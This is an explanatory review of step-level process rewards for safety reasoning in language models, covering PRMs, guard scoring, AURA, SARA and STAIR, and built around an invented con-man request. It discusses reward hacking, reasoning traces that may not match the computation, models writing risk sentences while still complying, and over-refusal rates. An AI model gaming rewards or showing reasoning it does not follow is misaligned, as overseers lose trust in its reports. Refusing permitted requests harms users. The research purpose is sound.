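# Step-level process rewards for safety reasoning in language models

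## From scoring answers to scoring reasoning steps

A step-level process reward is a score that a training procedure gives to one step of a language model's written reasoning, separately from any score for the final answer. It applies to reasoning models, which write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they reply to the user. Researchers first used step scores to make models better at mathematics, and more recently several groups have used them for safety. These groups want a model to notice, while it is still reasoning, that a request is harmful, and to still help when a request only sounds harmful.

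Take an invented request. A user says he is writing a crime novel and wants the exact text message that his con man sends to pensioners to get their bank codes. It has to be convincing enough to work. The novel may or may not exist, and the message would work either way. Suppose the model's trace runs like this:

1. The user wants a scene from a crime novel about a con man.
2. Novels depict crimes all the time, so this request needs no special care.
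3. A convincing message names a bank, sets a deadline and asks for the code.
4. I will write the message out in full.

The answer then contains a usable scam text. An outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, would give this attempt a 0. A process reward depends on the trace, and it is step-level when individual steps get their own scores. A step can be a sentence, as here, or a longer block between tags. A sensible scorer would pass step 1, which is true, and fail step 2, where the fictional framing misled the model.

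Reinforcement learning shows why the single 0 is a poor teacher. The model makes several attempts at the same request, and training then makes the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this, attempt $i$ out of $G$ gets an "advantage" computed from the rewards $r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

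Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of all $G$ rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation. Say the model makes four attempts at the con-man request and two of them are good, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With an outcome reward, every word of an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Step 1 probably opens all four attempts, so training makes it more likely twice and less likely twice. In a bad attempt, step 2, which is the mistake, gets the same −1 as step 1, which is true. Over many attempts, training does separate the two steps, because step 2 appears mostly in bad attempts, but no single score shows which step was wrong.

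Outcome rewards also reward a model for reaching a safe answer by luck. A model might work through steps 2 and 3 and then decline at the last moment because a phrase in its draft resembled something it usually refuses. Since the answer is safe, the whole trace, including step 2, gets a reward of 1. *SafeGRPO* (2025), a training method for models that read images as well as text, is motivated by the problem that an answer can look safe even when the reasoning before it was unsafe or inconsistent.

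### The origin in mathematics

Work on scoring reasoning steps began with mathematics, largely because its answers are easy to check. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind, using a set of primary-school word problems called GSM8K. They counted wrong final answers, and also wrong steps in solutions whose final answer was right. A model that learned only from final answers got nearly the same share of answers wrong (23.5%) as a model that imitated human-written solutions (22.3%). But among the correct answers, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the imitator's. In one of these solutions, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model reaches the right total for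 two days (12), but claims along the way that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong, and the paper's ranges for 19.8% and 11.4% overlap, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and far more human labels. Labellers working for OpenAI marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in most solutions, and produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores a partial trace or its latest step. To test it, they had a generator write many solutions to each problem and selected the one to which the PRM gave the highest product of step scores. The selected solutions were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The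 PRM beat both a reward model trained on outcomes and majority voting, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per problem, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model.

Lightman and colleagues attributed this to credit assignment, which means working out which parts of an attempt made it succeed or fail. Most attempts at hard problems contain an error, so labelling another whole solution wrong adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the error is. They also argued for process supervision on safety grounds, because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse, while outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour. They did not know whether their results would hold outside mathematics. The 78.2% reflects how well the PRM chose among solutions. They did not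 train the generator against the PRM, so their results do not show what happens when a model learns from its scores.

Hundreds of thousands of human labels cost a lot of money. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with rollouts. A rollout is a completion sampled from some point in a trace through to a final answer. To label a step, a model finishes the solution from there several times, and a program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known one, $a^*$. The step's value is the share that match:

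$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

If 6 of 8 completions from a step end correctly, the step's value is 0.75. If only 1 of 8 ends correctly after the next step, the value falls to 0.125, and that next step probably contains the mistake. Wang and colleagues call this fraction the soft label. Their hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise, so both steps in the example would get a 1. They nevertheless trained on hard labels, mainly for convenience, and found that the choice made no substantial difference to the reward model. Against 160 steps that they labelled by hand, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step. Accuracy fell with more completions, presumably because a bad step gets a 1 if even one completion happens to end correctly.

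Lightman's labellers judged whether a step was correct, whereas a rollout value measures how often a particular model reaches the correct final answer from that step. A correct step early in a very hard problem can therefore have a low value, and a wrong step can have a high one if the model routinely repairs it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats correctness and value as the two basic meanings of a step label.

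Math-Shepherd's step scores worked as a training reward, raising a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. But the model reached 81.8% and 31.3% when trained with a learned outcome reward instead. Most of the gain therefore didn't require step-level scoring, which added about two points on each benchmark.

### DeepSeek's objections, and the position in 2026

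*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then showed that a model's reasoning could improve substantially without scoring its individual steps. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI used only fixed rules. A program checked the final answer or ran the model's code against tests, and a second rule checked that the reasoning trace was between the proper tags. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

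In a section on failed attempts, the team gave three reasons for abandoning PRMs. First, general reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because models may label steps poorly and human labeling does not scale. Third, the team wrote that using a PRM in training inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward stands for. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes extra computing power and complicates the process.

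They had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which samples several possible next steps, follows the promising ones and uses the final results to re-evaluate the earlier steps. Text offers exponentially more continuations than a chess position offers moves, so the team capped the number of branches, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The method also relied on a second model to estimate the value of each partial solution, and they found such a model hard to train well enough for the system to keep improving.

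DeepSeek-AI give no figures for any of this, and they add that their failures do not show that the methods cannot work. They grant that PRMs are good at re-ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but say that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit did not justify the extra computation.

That is still roughly where the field stands. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often beat outcome reward models at selecting or searching among multi-step solutions, provided the step scores are reliable. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and PRMs are prone to severe reward hacking. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a way to train PRMs from outcomes alone, but reports that they still do worse than PRMs trained on human step labels. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites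 a benchmark on which trained PRMs did worse than ordinary prompted language models when the problems differed from the training data. This is a reason to use a judge, a language model that rates text according to instructions, instead of a purpose-built PRM.

Step labels in mathematics are getting stricter. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes them from Lean, a program that mechanically checks formal proofs. No such program exists for safety, which has also received less attention. The summary of applications in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, code, text, multimodal reasoning, robotics and agents, but not safety.

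### What changes when the target is safety

Nobody can look up the right answer to the con-man request. In place of an answer key, safety training usually relies on another model's opinion. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, the safety reward is the probability that a guard model, a classifier for harmful text, assigns to the word "safe" as against "unsafe":

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \frac{p(\text{safe})}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

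The guard's errors carry over into rollout labels. Suppose that six of eight completions from a step contain the scene without a usable message and two include one. The step's value should be 0.75. If the guard passes all eight because the request is framed as part of a novel, the step gets 1.0, and any PRM trained on that label learns the same error.

DeepSeek-AI decided against learned reward models for mathematics but trained one for safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. In the final training stage, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The safety model evaluated the reasoning as well as the final summary, so it provided a kind of process reward, though it gave a single score for the whole response.

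One solution is to write an answer key in advance. *ARMOR* (2025) splits the trace into an analysis of the user's strategy, an analysis of the intent and a safety check, and has GPT-4o grade each against a prepared correct answer. This helps only on prompts whose true intent someone has already written down. Without such a key, graders may disagree about what a good step is. *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns document retrieval rather than safety, reports an audit of its step labels that found almost perfect agreement on answer steps (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance) but barely better than chance agreement on reasoning steps (0.12). Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that audit, but they are the kind that safety training has to score.

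Safety can also conflict with helpfulness, a problem that does not arise when scoring arithmetic. The easiest way for a model to be harmless is to refuse everything, but refusing harmless requests is over-refusal. On DeepSeek-AI's own test of 1,120 questions, adding a separate risk-control system to R1 cut unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. The safety value of a step therefore depends on how the designer weighs safety against helpfulness. For example, after the step "this message would work outside the novel too", one rollout may refuse outright and another may write a tense scene that never quotes the message in full. A score based only on safety rates them equally, although the scene is more helpful. STAIR, a tree-search method, includes helpfulness in the reward it passes back to earlier steps, and *RAPO* (2026) adds a general reward to its risk-awareness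 score to keep the model useful.

Scoring reasoning steps is also difficult because a model has to mention a harm in order to recognise it. The judge prompt in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) awards half a point if the trace identifies and analyses every key risk on a prepared list, and another half if the trace contains nothing harmful, which includes any analysis of specific techniques that could serve a prohibited act. A step such as "the message works by setting a false deadline and asking for the code" explains why the request is dangerous, but it also describes how to run the scam. A strict judge could withhold the second half-point because of the same sentence that earned the first, and a model trained this way may learn to describe risks vaguely.

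The last difference is that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, while a refusal needs no sound reasoning. Even an outcome reward therefore partly rewards sound reasoning in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-trained reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time, so it had in effect learned to check steps. They warned that this might not carry over to other domains, where bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated result.

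If step scores improve safety as their designers hope, a model trained on them should decide sooner whether to help, help in part or refuse. This choice is its safety decision. The decision point is the earliest step after which the model, if told to answer immediately, reliably gives the answer it would have given after finishing its reasoning. In the con-man trace, that is probably step 2. Does training on step scores move the decision point earlier, or does the model just write a paragraph about risk and decide as late as before?

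The other doubt is whether the written reasoning can be trusted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a PRM which rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable, and experiments with learned rewards have already produced this sort of reward hacking. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that the written trace need not match the computation behind the answer, and *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) still calls the match doubtful. A model could learn that "this request may cause harm" earns reward, write the sentence every time, and still provide the scam text. Higher step scores therefore may not show whether the model has learned to recognize the scam inside the novel or only which sentences score well.

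## What makes a reasoning step count as safe

Researchers use three different tests of whether a reasoning step is safe, and a step can pass one and fail the other two. Some check the step's content for anything harmful. Others look for recognition, where the step identifies the risk in the request and then refuses, stops or turns to something safer. Others estimate the step's value, defined as the share of rollouts from that point that end in a safe answer.

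Suppose the model gets the con-man request again and reasons like this:

1. The user wants a text message for a scene in his crime novel.
2. Crime readers dislike vagueness, so the wording should be exact.
3. A message this exact could also fool real pensioners, but he is a novelist, so I will write it in full.
4. Naming a bank, setting a deadline and asking for the code is how the real scam works, so I will show a pensioner reading the message and leave its wording out.

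From the end of each step, the model finishes the trace eight times, and someone counts the answers that contain no usable scam text. With invented counts, the labels might be:

| Step | Harmless content? | Recognises the risk and acts on it? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | Doubtful | Yes | 8/8 = 1 |

Step 2 looks like ordinary writing advice and would pass a content check. Only its value shows that it is unsafe. Seven of its eight rollouts end in a working scam text because the step commits the model to exact wording.

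In step 3, the model names the danger and then plans to comply. Most content checks would pass this step too, because the model has only planned the message and hasn't written it yet. The step fails on recognition because the warning doesn't change the model's plan. Its value is slightly higher than step 2's, perhaps because a model that has just mentioned real pensioners is more likely to reconsider, but a difference of one rollout could easily be chance. Step 4 prevents the harm, but a strict content check could fail it for explaining how the scam works.

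Step 1 does nothing wrong but gets a "no" for recognition. Most steps in any trace are like this, so it makes little sense to require recognition from every step. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a trace as safe if at least one sentence recognises the harmful intent and acts on it, or if a guard model finds the whole trace safe. The second condition covers traces that stay harmless without ever mentioning the user's intent. This rule is lenient, because a trace that spells out the scam and then refuses still counts as safe.

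Training on content and training on recognition also produce models that behave differently. Zhou and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on a guard's score for the whole trace and another on how early a sentence of recognition appeared. They then attacked both models by writing the opening of each one's reasoning for it. The model trained on content gave safe answers more often (99.4% against 93.3%), while the one trained on recognition produced safety-aware traces more often (71.6% against 64.2%).

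### People, judges, guards and rollouts

Human labellers can apply the content and recognition tests directly, but they cannot determine a step's value from its text alone. A labeller who marks step 2 as dangerous is guessing what the model will do next.

A judge's main advantage is that the designer can choose the test by writing the criteria. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for explicit safety assessment, harmless content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and useful advice. One language model writes guidelines for each prompt and a different one does the scoring, which is meant to reduce bias. The disadvantage is that a small change in the criteria can reverse a label. For example, step 4 could fail "Does this step introduce a danger?" but pass "Does this step deal with a danger?"

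Guard models are cheap to run and need no rubric from the user, and they mostly measure content.

Rollouts measure a step's value, but they take a lot of compute and the estimates are noisy. Running eight rollouts from each step of a 50-step trace requires 400 extra completions. If a step's true value is 0.5, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of about 0.18, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.375 is weak evidence about the step in between. The tree-search methods in the next section get their step labels from values of this kind.

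### Giving a guard model an unfinished trace

The guard score in *ThinkSafe* applies to a whole response. If the guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.72 and "unsafe" 0.18, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. The score measures the guard's confidence that the response is safe and doesn't measure the severity of the harm. A mildly harmful response can therefore score lower than a very harmful one if the guard is more confident that the mild one is unsafe.

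ThinkSafe used this score only to train a comparison model with GRPO. Its own method uses a guard model, Llama-Guard-3, to filter complete responses before training. Replacing Llama-Guard-3 with WildGuard made little difference. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the average of the harmful-response and over-refusal rates was 5.05% with Llama-Guard-3 and 4.86% with WildGuard. However, Llama-Guard-3 graded harmfulness in both tests, and neither guard had to assess an unfinished response.

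To score steps, a designer could give the guard the prompt $x$ and only the first $t$ steps of the response, $y_{\le t}$:

$$s_t = \frac{p(\text{safe}\mid x,y_{\le t})}{p(\text{safe}\mid x,y_{\le t}) + p(\text{unsafe}\mid x,y_{\le t})}$$

The arithmetic is the same, but the score now has a different meaning. There is no answer to assess yet, so a high score means only that the text so far looks harmless, not that the answer will be. After step 2 of the con-man trace, for example, a guard might give 0.94 while the value is 0.125. The guard's probabilities may also be less reliable on unfinished text if its developers trained it on finished replies.

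The score for a partial trace also reflects the earlier steps, not just the latest one. Suppose the guard gives 0.95, 0.94, 0.80 and 0.60 after the four steps. The 0.60 covers everything written so far, including the plan to comply in step 3. Subtracting the previous score isolates the latest step, but then step 4, which prevents the harm, gets −0.20, the lowest score in the trace. Scoring each step on its own avoids this carry-over but removes context, so "I will write it in full" looks harmless without the earlier text that explains what "it" is.

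Zhou and colleagues describe a related problem with complete traces. A trace that goes along with a harmful request but contains no explicit instructions can still get a moderately positive guard score, such as 0.3, so they added a judge that reads individual sentences.

### AURA: separate scores for coherence and risk

In *AURA*, Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) built a PRM specifically for step safety. They focused on advice that is dangerous only in context, such as telling someone who is driving to answer a text message right away. Their PRM, AffordRanker, scores each step separately for coherence and safety, which makes it possible to distinguish a muddled step from a dangerous one. The coherence score measures whether the step follows from the earlier ones, and the safety score measures whether it introduces or relies on an action likely to cause harm.

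The training data began with 186 unsafe contexts from one existing dataset and 2,369 descriptions of objects and their uses from another. GPT-4o expanded these into scenes of about 250 words, each with at least two human activities that might conflict. For every scene, the team generated questions with an ordinary goal, questions implying property damage and questions implying injury to a person. The finished set has 2,550 scenes, 7,506 questions and 15,011 traces of up to seven steps. GPT-4o labelled each step for coherence and safety, producing 208,862 labels. To get more examples of incoherence, the team had a model replace three or four steps in some traces with irrelevant ones.

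A second check used a language model and removed traces in which the model disagreed with at least two step judgements. The prompt for this check describes the labels as human-annotated, although GPT-4o had produced them, which may have made the model more likely to agree with them.

AffordRanker itself is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reads the scene, the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and writes the two labels. For a trace of $t$ steps, the total is

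$$RW = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\left(E_{pc}^{(j)} + E_{av}^{(j)}\right)$$

where $E_{pc}$ is the coherence score and $E_{av}$ the safety score. The system samples several traces and keeps the one with the highest total. Before that, the answering model writes two attempts, criticises them and drafts a better answer, and all of this goes into the prompt for the new traces.

The paper is inconsistent about what a score of 1 means. The definitions use 1 to mark an error on either score, but the labelling prompt uses it to mean coherent on one score and dangerous on the other. The selection rule adds the two scores and selects the highest total, which makes sense only if 1 is good on both. The reported safety gains suggest that the software reverses some labels, but anyone reusing the data would have to check.

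The labels also confuse causing a danger with mentioning one. In a published example, a user asks what happens if someone trips on an extension cord while carrying a heavy load. The step saying that a cord can be a tripping hazard is labelled unsafe, but the next step, saying that a heavy load can block a person's view of hazards such as a cord, is labelled safe. Both are sensible warnings. The labelling prompt's test is whether a step "introduces or implies a risk", so step 4 of the con-man trace would probably be labelled unsafe, which is the opposite of a recognition label.

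On held-out steps with a balanced mix of labels, AffordRanker reached an F1 of 0.82 for safety and 0.88 for coherence. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that were flagged correctly with the share of all steps needing a flag that were caught. Four PRMs built for general reasoning scored between 0.32 and 0.37 for safety, and the better of two reward models trained on human safety preferences scored 0.65. AffordRanker had an advantage over these models because GPT-4o wrote the test labels by the same rules as the training labels, so the 0.82 measures how well it reproduces GPT-4o's labels.

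It misclassified fewer than 12% of cases with ordinary goals, but more than 28% of those about physical harm. It did worst on steps 2 to 4, where its F1 for safety was about 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.94 on the first step and 0.93 on the last. It often missed risks that the text only implied, such as hiking on exposed ridges in a thunderstorm. It also sometimes judged well-written advice safe despite a dangerous setting, such as football tactics for players on an open field during lightning. Step 2 of the con-man trace is a similar case.

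The complete system made answers safer, but the step scores account for only part of the gain. A judge compared each answer with a reference trace from the dataset and counted the answers that were at least as safe. Averaged over five models, 22% of answers met this standard without AURA, 26% with step scores alone, 38% with self-criticism alone, and 65% with both and eight candidates. The judge's instructions also mention coherence, which AffordRanker selects for, so the 65% may be partly due to coherence rather than safety.

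Adak and colleagues also measured how often harmful requests succeeded, counting a success when GPT-4o rated the response below 5 on a ten-point safety scale:

| Test set | No AURA | Step scores only | Self-criticism only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 17% | 13% | 10% | 9% |
| STREAM | 18% | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| AURA's own data | 42% | 35% | 28% | 24% |

On the two outside benchmarks, which consist of multi-turn conversations, adding step scores to self-criticism lowered the rate by only one percentage point. In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, human annotators judged the full system's answer safer than the unaided model's 81% of the time. That result supports the system as a whole but doesn't show how much AffordRanker contributed.

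### Where one step ends and the next begins

A reasoning trace has to be divided into steps before the steps can be scored. Tags are the tidiest way to do this, because a judge can then assess each tagged section by criteria that suit it, as in *ARMOR*. But the model has to learn the format first, and one tagged section may contain both a plan to comply and a later refusal.

Treating each sentence as a step requires no special format and shows more precisely where something went wrong, but it can separate ideas that belong together. Zhou and colleagues give their judge the user's prompt and one sentence at a time, so it may miss a refusal whose reason is in the previous sentence. Paragraphs keep the reason and the decision together but, like long tagged sections, can hide a bad sentence among good ones.

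Adak and colleagues avoided the problem by prompting for a list of up to seven steps, each containing one fact or action. In their pilot studies, five to eight steps were enough for most harmful lines of reasoning. They left traces of varying length for later work. AffordRanker was therefore trained on short, orderly lists. It may have more difficulty with the long traces of current reasoning models, which include repetition and backtracking.

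The cut can change the score even when every word stays the same. SARA, the training method of Zhou and colleagues, includes a score for early recognition:

$$R^{SA} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences and $k^*$ is the position of the first sentence that recognises the risk and acts on it, counting from 0. If there is no such sentence, the score is 0. Applying the same formula to other ways of cutting the con-man trace gives:

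| Cut | Pieces | First piece with recognition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 split into its reason and its decision | 5 | None, if the judge wants both in one piece | 0 |
| The four steps as written | 4 | Fourth | 0.25 |
| Steps 1–2 and steps 3–4 as paragraphs | 2 | Second | 0.5 |
| The whole trace as one block | 1 | First | 1 |

The scores for the two larger cuts hold only if the judge credits the refusal despite the plan to comply just before it. The score also depends on the length of the trace. If four harmless sentences followed the refusal, the score for the original four-step cut would rise from 0.25 to 0.625, although the model recognised the risk no sooner.

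An average of content labels can rise when the same trace is cut into more steps. If a strict judge fails only step 4, the average is 0.75 over four steps, 0.5 over two paragraphs and 0 for a single block. Multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank mathematical solutions, lowers the score when a trace is cut more finely. Four steps that each score 0.9 give a product of 0.66, while eight give 0.43. Two safety scores are therefore comparable only if the traces were cut in the same way.

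Rollout values depend less on how the reasoning is split into steps. The value after step 2 is 0.125 whether step 2 ends a sentence or a paragraph, because the model continues from the same text. A coarser split only gives fewer values. With the two paragraphs, the values are 0.125 and 1, and the plan to comply in step 3 gets no value of its own.

### Agreement between judges and people

Zhou and colleagues report 95% agreement between their sentence judge and human evaluation, which is direct evidence that a language model can apply a recognition test much as people do. But raw agreement can overstate how good a judge is when one label is much more common than the other. If only one sentence in twenty recognises the risk, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with people 95% of the time while missing every sentence that does recognise it. The share of sentences in the sample that recognise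 the risk therefore matters as much as the agreement rate.

Annotators in AURA's human study judged questions and whole responses, but not individual steps. They reviewed 50 examples from each of the three question types. They agreed closely on whether a question was harmful in its setting (a kappa of 0.83) and less closely on whether a response was safe and helpful (0.62). Their most common verdict on the responses was "safe and helpful", yet GPT-4o had marked 45% of the steps in the dataset as unsafe. Many of those steps may only mention a danger, as in the extension-cord example, which would explain the contrast, but confirming this would require human labels on the individual steps.

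## Tree search that generates step-level safety data

Estimating a step's value takes several rollouts, and running the same number of rollouts for every step wastes computing power on steps that are clearly bad. Monte Carlo tree search runs more rollouts through the steps that have scored well so far. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to safety for two chat models, Qwen-2 (7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion). This version, Safety-Informed Monte Carlo Tree Search, produces a value for every step it visits, although the model grades only final answers.

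### The warm-up

Ordinary chat models don't divide their replies into steps, so Zhang and colleagues first taught both models a format that does. They took 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset and 10,000 from a general one, and had GPT-4o write a structured trace for each. Each trace contains a problem analysis and a plan, then titled reasoning steps separated by markers, and a final answer. They instructed GPT-4o to switch to risk analysis as soon as it identified a risk, even partway through a trace. They removed badly formatted traces and unsafe answers, then trained each model to imitate the remaining examples, which numbered slightly fewer than 20,000.

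The warm-up also taught the models to answer harmful requests with a clear refusal of at most one sentence and no further guidance, which Zhang and colleagues describe as common practice among proprietary models. For the con-man request, that means "Sorry, I can't help with that" rather than a scene in which a pensioner reads a message whose text is never shown. This training matters because the search can only find answers that the model sometimes writes.

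### How the search works

The user's prompt is the root of the tree, and each node below it is one reasoning step. A path down from the root is therefore a partial trace. One iteration goes like this:

1. Selection: starting at the prompt, the program repeatedly moves to the next step with the highest UCB1 score, explained below, until it reaches a step that has no continuations yet.
2. Expansion: if that step has already had a rollout, the model writes four alternative next steps and the program picks one at random.
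3. Rollout: the model finishes the trace from there and gives a final answer.
4. Self-rating: the same model rates the answer for safety and helpfulness, and a formula turns the two ratings into a reward.
5. Backpropagation: the program updates the average reward of every step on the path back to the prompt.

The search runs for 200 iterations per prompt, then gives one rollout to any step that has had none. The model samples at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely wordings more common and helps the four alternatives differ.

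UCB1 is a standard rule for balancing steps that have done well against steps that the search has hardly tried. The score of step $i$ is

$$v_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_i}{n_i}}$$

where $v_i$ is its average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it, $N_i$ is the number of visits to the step before it, and $c$ is a constant that STAIR sets to 1.5. Suppose the search has reached a certain point 30 times. One next step has averaged 1 over 16 visits and another has averaged 0.375 over 4 visits. Their scores are about 1.69 and 1.76, so the search tries the second one again despite its lower average. If the new reward leaves that average unchanged, the score falls to about 1.62 and the search goes back to the first.

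When the search ends, a program looks for pairs of alternative next steps after the same partial trace. It keeps a pair if the difference between the two steps' values exceeds one threshold and the higher value exceeds another. STAIR trains its models on these step preference pairs.

### Deriving the reward

The self-ratings are coarse. The model labels an answer safe or unsafe, which becomes $S = 1$ or $S = -1$. It also scores helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a program rescales this to $H$ between −1 and 1. With even spacing, a rating of 4 becomes 0.5. The reward is

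$$R = S\cdot H + 2S$$

Zhang and colleagues wanted a reward with three properties. Every safe answer has to get a higher reward than every unsafe one. More helpfulness has to raise the reward of a safe answer and lower that of an unsafe one, because better instructions for a crime do more damage. Finally, at some fixed level of safety, the reward has to equal the helpfulness rating plus a constant, and at some fixed level of helpfulness, it has to equal the safety rating plus a constant. On harmless prompts, where every answer is safe, the search then behaves like an ordinary search for helpful answers, because adding the same constant to every value doesn't change which step has the highest score.

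They assume that the effect of helpfulness on the reward depends only on safety, so $\partial R/\partial H = F(S)$. Integrating gives $R = F(S)\cdot H + G(S)$ for some function $G$. If $C_2$ is the fixed level of helpfulness at which the reward has to match the safety rating, then $C_2 F(S) + G(S) = S + c$, where $c$ is now an arbitrary constant. Substituting for $G$ gives

$$R = F(S)\cdot H + S - C_2 F(S) + c$$

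The second property requires $F$ to have the same sign as $S$, and the simplest choice is $F(S) = S$. With $c = 0$ and $C_2 = -1$, the formula becomes

$$R = S\cdot H + S + S = S(H + 2)$$

Since $H$ is never below −1, the bracketed term is never below 1. The reward therefore always has the same sign as $S$, and every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one. With the binary safety label, rewards range from 1 to 3 for safe answers and from −3 to −1 for unsafe ones.

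Constants other than 2 can also work. $S(H + 1.5)$ would still rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, but $S(H + 1)$ would not, because a curt refusal and a completely unhelpful unsafe answer would both earn 0. The constant 2 gives safety the most weight this family of formulas allows, because it corresponds to the lowest possible $C_2$.

Here are three possible answers to the con-man request, with two simpler rewards for comparison:

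| Answer | S | H | H alone | S + H | S(H + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scene that never quotes the message | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Complete scam text | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

Helpfulness alone would put the scam text first, and a plain sum would put it level with the refusal.

### What the step values favour

Suppose the model considers two ways to begin its trace. Step A reads "The user wants a text message for a scene in his crime novel." Step B reads "This asks for a working fraud message, so I will decline." Four rollouts from A produce two curt refusals, one safe scene and one complete scam text. A's value is

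$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2.5 - 3}{4} = 0.375$$

Every rollout from B ends in a curt refusal, so B's value is 1. If the gap between A's and B's values is large enough, the resulting pair labels B as the better step, even though A is true and leads to the best answer of the three. That label is defensible when one in four of A's rollouts produces a scam text.

The reward doesn't depend on how long the model takes to decide, so a refusal after twelve steps earns as much as one after two. B still beats A because it decides immediately, while A could lead to a mistake later. Pairs like this could teach a model to decide earlier, but they could also teach it to refuse before considering a safe way to help.

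Safe answers rank above unsafe ones, but safe steps don't always rank above unsafe steps, because a step's value is an average over its rollouts. If three of four rollouts from a step produce the safe scene and the fourth produces the scam text, the step's value is 1.125, which is higher than B's value of 1, although B never leads to harm. When the scene and the scam text are the only possible results, a step beats certain refusal as long as fewer than 27% of its rollouts contain the scam. STAIR's threshold might discard a pair with values of 1.125 and 1. But if only one in eight rollouts contains the scam text, the step's value is 1.81, and a threshold is less likely to discard the pair. This gap seems to me more serious than any problem with the choice of the number 2, and limiting the share of unsafe rollouts would close it.

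The search can also make a step look safer than it is. Suppose it finds a continuation of step A that leads to the safe scene every time. UCB1 will then send most later visits through that continuation. If the next 16 visits all earn 2.5, A's value rises from 0.375 to 2.075. But the model itself hasn't changed, so when it answers a user without a search, it may still produce the scam text a quarter of the time after writing A. The value of a heavily visited step thus describes how the model does with the search, which can be much better than how it does alone.

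On harmless requests, a curt refusal also earns 1, but a fully helpful answer earns 3. If the model wrongly labels a share $q$ of these helpful answers unsafe, their average reward is $3 - 6q$, so refusal earns more on average once $q$ exceeds one third. These errors are most likely on requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

Dong (2025), who helped develop the method, acknowledged a related problem in a talk also titled *STAIR*. His group had used the framework to make RealSafe-R1, a safer version of DeepSeek-R1, and found that it refused too often in some conversations. He didn't attribute this to a particular part of the method. The one-sentence refusals in the warm-up are as plausible a cause as the reward.

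### Forecasting the answer or judging the step

STAIR's step values are forecasts of how the model will rate its final answer, and Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as one for "outcome evaluation" in the abstract of the conference version. No judge reads the step itself, so its value doesn't depend on whether it is true or relevant. If the model wrote "Text messages can't mention banks, so I will decline" and then always refused, this false step would have the same value as step B. Steps such as the earlier advice to make the message's wording exact can still get a low value.

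*PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also uses a tree search, but a judge scores each step for safety. It is for models that read images as well as text. Each trace has four steps: an analysis of the user's question, a description of the image, reasoning about the two together and the answer. This structure suits handling attacks in which the text and the image are harmless separately but harmful together. In one example, the text gives a code for replacing the words in the image, and the decoded title asks for steps to tell someone a bad word.

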